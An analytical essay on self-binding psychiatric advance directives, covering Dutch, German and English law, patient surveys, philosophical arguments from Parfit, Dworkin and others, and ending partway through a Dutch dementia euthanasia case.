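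A self-binding directive does not by itself authorise anyone to act. Authorisation requires a legal procedure that can take more than four weeks, but a patient can deteriorate within days. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient who everyone, including the court, agreed needed immediate treatment. The authorisation should have taken three days but did not arrive in time. Some professionals therefore do not recommend directives and instead record their patients' wishes in simpler, non-binding documents.

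Dutch courts rarely authorise compulsory care on the basis of a self-binding directive. Dwang in de zorg's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024), which tracks how the Dutch law on compulsory mental health care is working, counts 15,655 court authorisations in 2023. Those based on a self-binding directive had risen from an average of two a month to three, about 0.2 per cent of the total. Some Dutch researchers have proposed a faster route, in which the patient's psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. The draft bill that the government put out to consultation in March 2025 includes a more modest change. It would add a definition of the self-binding directive to the law, according to the explanatory notes on Internetconsultatie, the Dutch site for public consultations.

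Section 1827 of the German Civil Code makes advance directives binding for both physical and mental illness. Directives can contain consent as well as refusals, but their use for self-binding is limited because section 1832 sets its own criteria for any treatment against a person's present wishes, and earlier consent does not replace them. A patient could write down that he wants early compulsory treatment, and his doctors would still have to wait until he met those criteria.

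England and Wales have no legal provision for self-binding directives either. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people refuse treatment in advance, but this helps P little because he is asking for treatment. He can also write a non-binding statement of wishes. Gergel, Owen and their colleagues suggest that someone in his position use existing law to request an assessment under the Mental Health Act as soon as particular signs appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that he needed to be in hospital, but they could take his document into account.

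The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which received Royal Assent that December, would give such documents a more official status. Section 44 defines an advance choice document as a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about admission, detention or treatment for mental disorder. The person must write it while they have capacity, and it applies to a later time when they don't. Health bodies in England and Wales would have to provide information about these documents and help people to write them, as they consider appropriate. They would also have to consider the particular benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital. P could use an advance choice document to list his warning signs and ask for early admission, but section 44 gives doctors no power to detain him on the basis of that request.

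Section 44 is not yet in force. A few other sections took effect in February 2026, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no timetable for most of the rest. The government is first revising the code of practice that guides professionals in using the Act. The government will hold a formal public consultation in early 2027, according to a minister's April 2026 answer published by Parallel Parliament. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts in England, expects the first significant reforms in 2028 and full implementation to take about a decade.

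### Do patients want to bind themselves?

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the largest study of patients' opinions, a British survey from late 2017. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 of the people with bipolar disorder who completed it qualified for the study. Participants answered whether a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, having read that it was a person's request that others respect their advance care plan even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. Of these participants, 719 (77 per cent) said definitely or probably yes, 120 (13 per cent) said neither yes nor no, and 90 (10 per cent) said probably or definitely no.

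The researchers then asked respondents to explain their views. After excluding unclear answers, they had 565 explanations: 463 (82 per cent) from people in favour, 37 (7 per cent) from people who were ambivalent and 65 (12 per cent) from people against. The earlier figures are a better guide to opinion, because fewer than a third of the ambivalent respondents gave a usable explanation, compared with about two thirds of the others. The table shows how often each reason came up, and many people gave more than one.

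| Reason | In favour (463) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My thinking is distorted when I am unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking can still be valid when I am unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as lower risk | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Benefits of principle, such as autonomy | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Practical harms | 2% | 22% | 9% |
| Harms of principle, such as loss of rights | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
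| Problems with drafting or carrying out the plan | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Supporters wrote mostly about their state of mind and much less about the damage they might do. Many described becoming a different person, and one wrote that suicidal plans return in each episode and seem like their true desires every time. One opponent enjoys mania, gets important things done during it, and expected psychiatrists to press for hospitalization anyway. Another feared a controlling family. A few opposed the idea because they trusted doctors more than plans, including one who did not want treatment based on "some guess made the previous year".

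Thirty-six per cent of those in favour had experienced detention, compared with 25 per cent of those against, so support did not depend on ignorance of what it is like. But the respondents came from a charity's mailing list and were mostly white British and well educated, and the response rate was under 6 per cent even with carers included. The question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, and it did not mention compulsory treatment. People can also use an advance care plan to ask doctors to keep them out of hospital, and at least one opponent had that kind of plan in mind. Support for what P specifically wants could therefore be higher or lower than 77 per cent.

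Gergel and colleagues also use the answers to address the worry that doctors might enforce a directive too early. Most respondents described a definite shift into distorted thinking, and only twelve doubted whether doctors could be sure that a patient had lost capacity. This is reassuring about severe episodes, which most of them were describing, but less so about the first week of an episode, when one of the Dutch patients could not tell excitement from hypomania.

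*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews in Germany with six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals, and a focus group with five researchers in ethics and law. One patient recalled a manic episode during which their colleagues tried and failed to have a legal guardian appointed. The patient went on to destroy a lot, and often wished the colleagues had succeeded. Others hoped early admission would spare them the shame and guilt that follow an episode, or get them out of hospital sooner. Patients and relatives generally saw early admission as help, even when it was involuntary, but were more critical of early forced medication.

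Participants also saw ways a directive could go wrong. A professional imagined a relative in conflict with the patient pulling out the document and announcing that it was time to use it. Some patients wanted more than one doctor to decide whether they had lost capacity. The researchers' focus group worried that doctors might follow a detailed directive without thinking again, even if the patient's liver values had changed since the last episode. The participants thought the opportunities outweighed the risks, provided that patients had support in drafting and hospitals had enough trained staff. Most had experience with other kinds of advance directive or crisis plan, but not with enforceable self-binding directives, which German law did not provide for.

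The Dutch interviews have a different limitation, because Van Melle and colleagues recruited patients who already had a directive and professionals who had mostly drafted or approved them. Three of the seven patients also worked for mental health institutions as peer experts, who use their own experience of illness to guide other patients. The study included no one who had considered a directive and decided against it, so its favourable findings are hardly surprising. Its accounts of late paperwork and slow courts are more persuasive, because they come from people who wanted the arrangement to succeed.

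### Do enforced directives help?

There is very little evidence on whether self-binding directives work. Gergel and Owen found no major empirical research on them in 2015, and most of what has been published since consists of opinions. Scholten and colleagues found that people in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom named many of the same benefits, including earlier treatment and shorter hospital stays, but the comparison did not measure whether those benefits occur. A Dutch psychologist estimated that delaying one patient's medication could double the length of her stay, but this is a clinician's impression of a single case.

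The evidence on ordinary psychiatric advance directives is much better. A recent review, *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, reports one meta-analysis in which they reduced involuntary commitments by 25 per cent and another in which advance statements, including crisis plans, reduced them by 23 per cent. In a French trial, patients who wrote directives with the help of peer workers also had fewer compulsory admissions. But these results don't cover directives that doctors enforced against a patient's refusal, and they may not generalise to them, because ordinary directives work by helping patient and doctor to agree.

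The usual measure of success may not suit self-binding. If P's directive worked as he intends, it would lead to a compulsory admission, perhaps one he would otherwise have avoided because his behaviour never quite met the threshold. A trial that counted compulsory admissions would record this as a failure. Gergel and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should not judge advance plans only by whether patients stay out of hospital and avoid compulsion. For P, it would make more sense to measure days in hospital, money and possessions lost, and whether he was glad of the treatment afterwards.

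Researchers have begun to ask patients that last question. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) is a case report on one person's experience of using a self-binding directive. Larger studies will be hard while so few people use these directives. At three authorisations a month, the Netherlands would take almost three years to reach a hundred cases.

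## When may an earlier directive override a present refusal?

A patient known as J.S. agreed to join a study of an experimental drug but later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyers decided that his earlier consent did not override his refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014), which retells the case from a 1982 Hastings Center Report article, adds that J.S. begged for another chance once he was back on his usual antipsychotic and learned what had happened.

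His regret does not prove the unit was wrong, because at the time it had only his signed consent and his refusal. Writers who would have honored the consent usually argue that the person refusing lacks capacity, that the earlier choice better reflects their settled values, that they will approve afterwards, or that people should be able to shape their lives over time. Each argument depends on a different assumption about the person's state when they refuse.

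### What fifty articles argue about

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed the reasons academic writers have given for and against these directives since 1981. Of the 50 articles they found, 38 mention that directives promote patients' autonomy and 26 that they diminish it. The table pairs some of the more specific reasons.

| In favour | Articles | Against | Articles |
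|---|---|---|---|
| Directives advance autonomy | 26 | Directives are paternalistic | 17 |
| They give effect to the authentic self | 18 | Past wishes should not automatically outrank present ones | 15 |
| Patients can define their own signs of lost capacity | 3 | Capacity is hard to assess | 18 |
| Treatment under a directive prevents harm | 20 | Directives may cause harm | 3 |

The reviewers counted a reason whenever an article mentioned it, even if the writer rejected it. The figures therefore measure what people discuss, not what they believe. Only seven of the articles offer empirical evidence for their conclusions.

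Both sides can often appeal to autonomy because the word has two meanings. It can mean doing what one wants at the moment without interference, which philosophers call negative liberty. It can also mean living by one's long-term plans and considered values. Enforcing a directive reduces the first and may increase the second. The reviewers suggest that anyone considering a directive should ask which kind matters more to them. This is sensible advice, but people would answer while planning ahead, and might answer differently when they later refuse.

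Many articles also fail to say which kind of directive they mean. A capacity-sensitive directive overrides only refusals that the person makes without decision-making capacity, while a capacity-insensitive one overrides competent refusals too. John Stuart Mill held that a contract to become a slave is void because it gives away the liberty that was the reason for respecting it. Some writers raise the same objection to self-binding, but the reviewers think it applies only to capacity-insensitive directives. Gergel and Owen, who are among the reviewers, had already limited P's directive to times when he lacks capacity, so following it never requires putting his past wishes above a competent present decision.

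### The later refusal lacks capacity

Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, use an invented patient to set out the capacity argument. Daniel, who is 23 and has schizophrenia, stopped his medication some weeks ago. His family called for help after he repeatedly hit his head against a wall. At the hospital he shouts that the psychiatrist wants to poison him and that he will never take anything from her. His sister then produces a directive he wrote about a year earlier. In it, he asks doctors not to give him drugs such as haloperidol if he becomes psychotic again, and says that a low dose of olanzapine or quetiapine works best for him.

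Scholten and colleagues would first try to help Daniel decide for himself, for instance by giving him time and bringing in a peer supporter. If that did not seem enough, a clinician would spend 20 to 30 minutes assessing his capacity. If he lacked capacity, someone else would have to decide as he would if he were competent. The directive is the best evidence of what he would decide. After that, the decision-maker would consider things he said while competent, then his known values, and his medical interests only if there was no other evidence.

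The directive therefore settles which drug Daniel should have, but not whether anyone may hold him down to give it. Scholten and colleagues are inclined to think not, at least at first, because the harm of physical force might outweigh the benefit. They would let him calm down and try to persuade him later, using force only as a last resort.

The most common objection is that clinicians cannot assess capacity reliably. Scholten and colleagues reply that assessors agree closely with one another. This shows that they apply the criteria in the same way, but not that the criteria correctly identify when a person can no longer decide. A mistake would be serious, because the argument for overriding a refusal works only if the person cannot make this particular decision at this particular time, even with help. The incapacity need not be temporary, so a directive could apply in the same way to someone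 who will never regain capacity.

### The dispute under the disability convention

A more radical objection is that nobody should lose the right to decide by failing such a test. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities had 177 ratifications when Scholten and colleagues wrote. The committee of experts that interprets it holds that everyone has legal capacity simply by being human, whatever their decision-making skills. In its view, testing people's capacity and deciding on their behalf both discriminate against people with mental disabilities. It says states should replace both practices with support for the person's own decisions, which others must respect "at all times, including in crisis situations".

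The committee also wants people with disabilities to be able to plan ahead, but Scholten and colleagues argue that this is incompatible with treating every present preference as a valid legal decision. Under that rule, Daniel revokes his directive by shouting at the psychiatrist. The directive would take effect only if he could not express a preference at all, as in a coma. But patients write these directives for mental health crises, when people usually express very clear preferences. If Daniel had instead written that he refused all medication, the committee's rule would give him what he asked for only because he is refusing it now, and he would get the same result if he had written nothing.

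To address this problem, the committee suggests that the person specify in the directive when it takes effect, without any assessment of capacity. This would be a stronger Ulysses contract than the one Gergel and Owen offer P, since it could bind him while he was still competent. Scholten and colleagues doubt that the committee can explain why a present refusal revokes an ordinary directive but not this one.

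Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner also support the convention but are more flexible. They would still assess a person's abilities, and if these fell below a threshold, someone who knew the person well could act on the intentions that best fitted who that person was. In Daniel's case that would probably mean following the directive, as Scholten and colleagues recommend. But under Bach and Kerzner's approach, the law would treat the decision as Daniel's own. Scholten and colleagues prefer to call it a decision made on his behalf, because that makes it clearer who is accountable if it goes wrong.

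They argue persuasively that the committee's rule would defeat most directives. They answer the charge of discrimination by saying that the same criteria apply to everyone, and that many people with mental disorders meet them while a substantial share of people without one do not. But clinicians are more likely to test someone whose refusal worries them, so they may still apply a neutral test mostly to psychiatric patients.

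### The earlier choice expresses settled values

On another view, a directive has authority because it expresses what the person really cares about, while the refusal does not. This can seem obvious to the person who wrote the directive. Stephenson and colleagues' 2026 case report on a directive in use describes a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, referred to as Jessica. She says "another personality takes over" when she is manic. She wants professionals to follow the plan she wrote when well, which she compares to being her own mother.

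Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, reply that outsiders can rarely tell which of two conflicting desires is authentic. Assuming that it is always the one in the contract presupposes what the argument is supposed to prove. People also genuinely change their values, and if their new values never counted as authentic, they would be permanently bound by their old ones. A desire can also be impulsive or self-destructive and still be authentic. Lundahl and colleagues suspect that people decide which choice would turn out better and then call the desire for it authentic.

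Jessica's attitude to olanzapine shows how hard it can be to separate the two. When manic, she stops taking it because she does not want to gain weight, and we could attribute that to her illness. But in the document she drafted while well, she warned against prescribing olanzapine in a crisis, since she would probably not take it, and asked for other drugs. She may have been making a practical concession to her manic self, or she may dislike gaining weight in both states but give it more importance when manic.

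Franklin-Hall proposes that a person has the authority to bind themselves only insofar as their earlier will better expresses the values they still hold than their later will does. This test does not require a true self. If Jessica still values her job and her children while manic, and her refusal puts both at risk, the directive may pass. If she has really stopped caring about the job, it is not enough that she cared when she wrote the directive, however deeply or long she had done so.

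This answers much of what Lundahl and colleagues say about changes of mind, but they still have a practical objection. Someone has to find out which values a person has kept, at a time when the person's own account of their values is in doubt.

### The person will approve afterwards

The law professor Alan Stone and a colleague set out the classic version of the "thank you" theory in 1975. As Stephenson and colleagues summarise it in the case report, a person's later approval can justify coercion only if the person also needed treatment and had lost and then regained capacity.

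Many patients do approve of their treatment afterwards. Owen, P's advocate above, and his colleagues reassessed 115 patients about a month after first testing their capacity. *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication*, in Psychiatric News, reports that 94 agreed to give their views on their treatment. Of the 35 who had fully regained capacity, 83 per cent said that others had made the right treatment decisions for them. The other 59 had not regained it, so under the theory their opinions could not yet justify the treatment.

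Larger studies show more disagreement. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers ten European countries and reports interviews with 1,353 patients, two thirds of its sample, three months after involuntary admission. Of these patients, 62.6 per cent approved of having been admitted. Approval was 57.7 per cent among those who had received forced medication and 64.6 per cent among those who had not. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which the share of patients who later thought their admission justified or their treatment beneficial ranged from 33 to 81 per cent. It also cites a study in which 51 per cent of committed patients said that they had been violated as a person during their care, which a patient could consistently say while also thinking the admission justified or the treatment beneficial.

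These figures are about involuntary care in general, and most of these patients had probably not asked for it in advance. The theory's main weakness is that a doctor has to act before the patient can thank anyone. Going by the European figures, a doctor who relied on future thanks would be wrong about more than a third of patients and could not know in advance which ones. The treatment may also produce the approval, as in Schelling's example of the families who try to undo a cult's teaching.

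A directive helps with both problems because the patient asks for the treatment beforehand. Jessica completed her document in August 2021. As she became manic the following year, she rejected it and said she had written it while depressed. This was partly true. Her psychiatrist had postponed a drafting meeting because her mood was so low, but the final version recorded that she had recovered, and a psychiatrist had confirmed her capacity. Doctors detained her in late 2022. When the researchers interviewed her in October 2023, she endorsed her original wishes and kept the self-binding part, but asked that police attend future assessments only if necessary.

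Jessica's approval matches a request she made before the detention, so the detention cannot have created the standard by which she judged it. A sceptic could still point out that she normally takes medication when well, and that J.S. changed his mind once he was back on his, so perhaps the medicated self is agreeing with itself. Jessica is also only one person. The researchers chose her partly because her case showed self-binding clearly, and she was keen to publicise it. At least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis, but only two mentioned using the document in planning her treatment.

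Later approval counts in this way only if the episode ends and the person then judges the treatment by standards that did not come from it.

### People should be able to shape their lives over time

The arguments so far leave it unclear what to do when a patient refuses competently. One reply is that respecting someone's autonomy means more than giving them what they want now, because they will also have to live with the results. If doctors accept P's refusal in the first week of an episode, he gets what he wants that week but then spends months dealing with an empty flat and a lost car. If they follow his directive, he loses control for a few weeks but keeps more of the life he wants. On this view, the directive has authority because it lets him direct what happens to him from then on, not because he wrote it first.

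This goes further than what Scholten and colleagues defend. They too understand autonomy as the ability to shape one's life by one's own idea of what is good, but they think doctors must respect a competent refusal. Lundahl and colleagues object that overriding a competent refusal is strong paternalism, even if the patient arranged it in advance. By the time the doctors act, the patient has changed their mind, and the doctors must restrain and medicate someone who can decide for themselves. A refusal can also be a way of shaping one's life. For example, the opponent in the British survey who gets things done when manic might refuse treatment with a definite future in mind.

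In *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003), Spellecy answers the charge of paternalism with Bratman's theory that a plan, unlike a strong desire, is meant to resist reconsideration. Standing and Lawlor take from Spellecy the idea that a genuine change of mind involves rationally reconsidering the plan. P's directive lapses if he has done that, but stands if he has only acquired a strong wish to go travelling.

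This gives doctors something to look for besides the content of the decision, but the standard is demanding. Most of us sometimes abandon plans on a whim, and nobody asks us to show that we reconsidered properly. The argument also depends on the later state being temporary. If P came out of the episode permanently preferring his manic life, following the directive would no longer let him shape his life as he wished.

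### A hard case: spiralling towards relapse

Standing and Lawlor defend enforcing an earlier directive while the patient is still competent. They focus on the period between remission and relapse, which they call spiralling, when warning signs have appeared but the person would still pass a capacity test. Their example, from Spellecy, is Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia. Her medication works well, but from time to time she decides she has been well for so long that she no longer needs it. She becomes distrustful, then paranoid, and eventually disappears and lives on the streets until police arrest her and an emergency room stabilises her.

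They point out that competence comes in degrees. Lucy may meet the legal threshold both when she signs a contract and when she refuses treatment, yet be less competent when she refuses. Doctors could compare the two levels, or require more competence than usual from someone who wants to override a carefully considered contract. Standing and Lawlor think even Ulysses might have passed an ordinary test while tied to the mast. He could have said that he knew the Sirens had killed everyone else, and that he could not imagine a better death than trying to be the first to reach them.

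Standing and Lawlor add that doctors have a duty of care to a vulnerable patient who foresaw this moment and asked for help. They think doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but not always. A father who lets his baby starve is no better than one who smothers it. In the same way, a doctor who stands by while Lucy relapses may be guilty of neglect.

They also compare her to a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If we cannot shout a warning, we may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does and still wants to cross, we let him go. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we can question the man as soon as we have stopped him, whereas doctors would ask Lucy what she wanted only after treating her until she was stable. By then she would no longer be in the state in which she refused, so the doctors would learn only what she thinks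 when well, which they already knew from the contract.

Standing and Lawlor use an imagined patient, Jack, to show how doctors could recognise a real change of mind. If Jack makes an appointment to cancel his contract and explains why, he has probably reconsidered. If he first objects when the police have picked him up and a psychiatrist is offering him medication, he probably has not. This is a useful rule of thumb, though people often discover what they think of an arrangement only when someone tries to enforce it. It also misses the start of Lucy's trouble, because she decides to stop her medication while she is still well and, under Standing and Lawlor's own rules, could cancel the contract that same day.

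Their safeguards exclude many doubtful cases. Patients would have to write the contract during remission, after earlier relapses, and could commit only to a treatment that had already worked for them. The contract would set a time limit, and patients could specify how much force they would accept. J.S. could not have bound himself under these rules, because nobody yet knew whether the experimental drug would help him.

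### A hard case: borderline personality disorder

People with borderline personality disorder often have intense, rapidly changing emotions and strong impulses to harm themselves. Lundahl and colleagues describe patients in Stockholm who come to an emergency unit and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they fear they could not otherwise resist suicidal impulses. Swedish law doesn't provide for this, but most psychiatrists in the researchers' earlier studies recognised the practice.

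The request looks very much like Ulysses's order to his crew. Lundahl and colleagues oppose granting it, partly because these patients, though distressed, generally keep their capacity even in a crisis. They can usually reason about their situation and respond to argument, so a doctor who detained them after they changed their minds would probably be overriding a competent decision. Some defenders of Ulysses contracts say that a patient's brain chemistry leaves them without free will. That argument would also allow compulsory care for healthy people, because if brain processes determine patients' choices, they determine everyone else's too.

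Lundahl and colleagues also doubt that compulsory care helps. Clinical guidelines advise against long admissions and compulsion for this group, because patients who hand over control in a crisis may lose the chance to learn how to cope with the next one. There is no evidence that admission protects them from suicide, and one study linked their use of crisis services to a higher risk later. That link is weak evidence of harm, since people in the greatest danger are likely to need such services most. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a very short detention, such as one lasting until the next day, has the same drawbacks.

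Lundahl and colleagues conclude that compulsory care is unjustified if there is significant doubt that it would help or that the patient lacks capacity, even if the patient agreed to it in advance. This gives the patient's request hardly any weight, since doctors may detain the patient without a contract if they are sure of both, and may not detain the patient even with one if they are unsure of either. They take no position on other diagnoses, but if their rule were applied generally, it would also stop doctors from treating Lucy while she was still competent.

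The two papers' positions on the Stockholm patients are closer than they seem. A request made during a crisis, for a kind of care that may not work, would also fail to meet Standing and Lawlor's safeguards. P's case differs because he makes his request while he is well and from long experience.

### When the refusing person is competent

The four justifications require different things of the later state, and they give different answers once the person refusing is competent.

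| Justification | What must be true of the later state | Can it override a competent refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capacity | The person cannot make this decision, even with help | No |
| Settled values | The earlier values are still theirs, and the refusal serves them worse than the directive | Yes |
| Later approval | It ends, and the person then judges by standards the treatment did not create | Not in the 1975 version, which requires a loss of capacity |
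| Shaping one's life over time | It passes, and the person has not rationally reconsidered the plan | Yes |

All four arguments rely on some continuity of values. Even the argument from capacity does, though it seems to be only about abilities, because Daniel's year-old directive is good evidence of what he would competently choose today only if he would still want much the same things. The arguments from later approval and from shaping one's life can allow his values to disappear for a while, as long as they return. Franklin-Hall's test is stricter, because the values must still be his during the episode.

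If a patient is competent when they refuse treatment, doctors can't justify overriding the refusal by citing a lack of capacity. Anyone who still wants to enforce the directive has to show that the values behind it have lasted or will return, and that the patient isn't refusing because they have reconsidered those values. Patients like P and Lucy can support such a claim with a record of wanting the same things each time they recovered from an earlier episode, but someone facing a change for the first time has no such record.

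## Does an earlier self keep its authority when values change for good?

Some changes of value never reverse. A religious convert may keep the new faith until death, and people with Alzheimer's disease do not recover. If the earlier self still has authority in such cases, that authority cannot rest on the old values returning or on a prediction of what the person will think after the change has passed.

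### The Russian who expects to lose his ideals

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case of this sort. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

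Parfit (1973) first told the story in *Later selves and moral principles*. The young man tells his wife that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who makes the request as only his later self. In Parfit's (1984) retelling in *Reasons and Persons*, the young man calls that person his "corrupted later self".

The husband can argue simply that he is able to release his wife from her promise. Most of us believe that someone of sound mind can always release us from a promise made to them, whatever the promise says. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary, but whose troops should still retreat if he then tells them to. A friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes may ignore your begging, as Ulysses's crew ignored his, but only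 because addiction and the Sirens' song cloud a person's judgement. Psychiatric directives that depend on lost capacity have a similar basis. This exception does not cover the middle-aged landowner, because his judgement is not clouded.

Parfit suggests that the man's wife can reply that she made the promise to somebody else. This is a better reply than the one he sets aside, that a man who gives up such ideals can't be thinking properly. On Parfit's view, memories, intentions and traits of character link people to their own past, and there may be many of these links or few. He compares a person to a nation. The Norman Conquest weakened the continuity of England's people and political system, and once we know by how much, there is no further fact to discover about whether the same nation survived. We can divide a life into successive selves as we divide English history into periods. If the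 young man no longer exists, nobody can release his wife from her promise, just as nobody can release us from a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

Parfit says only that the wife might plausibly see it this way. He also considers the worry that people could talk about past selves to escape their obligations. A man who robbed a bank this morning might blame his past self, but others could more plausibly answer that it was him. The wife loves the young man she married and sincerely believes he is gone, so she isn't making a convenient excuse. But her sincerity doesn't settle the question, because her husband may just as sincerely believe that he is the same man and has grown up.

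Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the wife's reply undermines the original arrangement. Parfit finds some force in the idea that people can bind only their present selves. But on that principle, the young man had no right to sign away land that would belong to his later self. He could give away only what he inherited while still a socialist, and he would then have no wish to revoke the gift.

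Beck also points out that the wife changes over the twenty years too. If she is now a new self, an earlier woman made the promise and it does not bind her. If enough of the earlier woman remains for the promise to partly bind her, the same is probably true of her husband, who has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. She made her promise to all of him, not just to the socialist in him, so he should keep some of his right to release her. Beck adds that if losing his ideals amounts to dying, she is his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

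The young man could have avoided part of this trouble by promising the land to the peasants, since they would then have been the ones entitled to release him. But on Parfit's view that promise would also weaken over time, because the middle-aged man has fewer links to the young man who made it. If we divide a life into selves, the later man can't cancel the earlier man's arrangements, but it is also harder to see why they bind him at all.

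### Margo and her directive

The second of these effects matters more for advance directives in dementia. If dementia turns someone into a different person, their directive is an instruction about how to treat someone else. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin therefore has to assume that someone remains the same person through even the most serious dementia. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he accepts that many of his conclusions would fail if this were wrong.

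The debate centres on a real woman called Margo. A medical student, Andrew Firlik, met her when she had advanced Alzheimer's disease. She did not remember her caretakers' names and listened to the same songs again and again, but she enjoyed reading and painting, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagines that, years earlier, Margo said nobody should prolong her life if she developed dementia, and that she now has a treatable illness that will kill her if doctors do nothing.

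Dworkin thinks they should do what she asked, partly for her own good. Sergeant (2024) explains in *The problem of value change* that Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, in how our days feel, from critical interests, in whether our lives succeed as a whole. Margo's painting serves her experiential interests. But if she once thought that spending the end of her life with dementia would spoil her life as a whole, her critical interests count against treatment, and Dworkin gives these more weight.

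Dworkin's other argument is about autonomy, which he thinks matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own character and convictions. He rejects as inadequate the common explanation that people usually know best what is good for them, because we also let people do what they themselves think is bad for them, as many smokers do. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to shape their life around their character and convictions. Carers should still look after their interests, but their present wishes no longer count as exercises of autonomy. The decisions they made while they had the ability still count, and Dworkin calls the right to have others respect those decisions precedent autonomy.

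Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man begs while in his right mind, Dworkin would give him the transfusion, because the man has made a new decision. But if an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled to learn on recovering that he had received blood, Dworkin thinks that giving it to him would violate his autonomy.

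Dworkin would give blood to a man who asks for it while thinking clearly, even if everyone expects him to be appalled tomorrow. So expected regret doesn't explain why the deranged man's plea fails to cancel his document. It fails because he can't exercise autonomy when he makes it, whatever he will think later. The argument can therefore apply to Margo, who will never recover to regret anything. Dworkin admits that it has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment that they earlier refused, he thinks giving it would violate their autonomy, though people may be too humane to say no.

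He limits the right to people who actually made a decision about the situation they are now in. Margo's relatives could not invoke it just because she had always been active and would have hated to live like this.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser sides with the patient as she is now. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* divides her case against Dworkin into two objections. The epistemic one is that healthy people know little about what living with dementia will be like for them, and the moral one is that treatment should serve the patient's current interests. In a passage that *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes, Dresser allows that dignity and privacy may be part of an ordinary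 competent person's well-being, but calls it nonsense to say that they affect many patients with severely reduced abilities. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) adds that society has legal and moral duties to protect people with disabilities, including those with dementia.

Her epistemic objection is good advice for anyone writing a directive, but it is weaker against people who have nursed a parent through the disease. The moral objection does not depend on ignorance, but it seems to leave our former values with no weight. Suppose Margo had been a vegetarian on principle for fifty years and now happily eats whatever she is served. If only her present interests count, her carers have no reason to keep giving her vegetarian meals, yet many families would feel that the carers do have a reason.

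The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks both of them give up on the patient's own values too early. Her paper *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) disputes two of Dworkin's premises: that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. She thinks they keep both capacities for as long as they can value things, which means holding convictions about what is good and not merely having desires. One of her examples is a patient who could not name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom, but volunteered for research because she believed she should help her "fellow man".

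Respecting patients' values can mean refusing them something they want. A man with dementia may badly want a new truck without realising that buying it would use up the money he is determined to leave to his grandchildren. He needs someone to work out the consequences, but the aim of leaving them the money is still his own.

Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes a patient who still cares deeply about certain things but has no sense of having a whole life that she could judge as a success or a failure. Dworkin thinks critical interests require that sense, while Jaworska thinks caring is enough. Dworkin's requirement seems odd, since plenty of healthy people rarely think about their lives as a whole, and we do not usually give their convictions less weight. But Jaworska's argument may not apply to Margo, because it is hard to tell whether she values her painting or only enjoys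 it.

### The Dutch coffee case

A Dutch case closely resembles Dworkin's hypothetical, except that the doctor ended the patient's life instead of withholding treatment. Since 2002, Dutch law has allowed doctors to perform euthanasia under strict conditions, including on the written request of someone who can no longer express their will. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes the first case that led to a prosecution.

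The patient was a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and the patient was determined to avoid that herself. Shortly after her diagnosis she signed a directive asking for euthanasia when she was "still somewhat competent" but could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed it to ask for euthanasia "when I consider the time right". By the end of that year she often said at home that she wanted to die, always adding that she did not mean now.

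When she moved into a nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician there to carry out the directive. The geriatrician asked her several times whether she wanted to die, and she answered, in effect, that it was not yet bad enough. One doctor saw her looking cheerful, but she also showed signs of severe distress. Two independent physicians were consulted. In 2016 the geriatrician secretly put a sedative in her coffee. She drew back as the geriatrician inserted the drip, then woke during the injection and tried to sit up. Her family held her down while the geriatrician finished.

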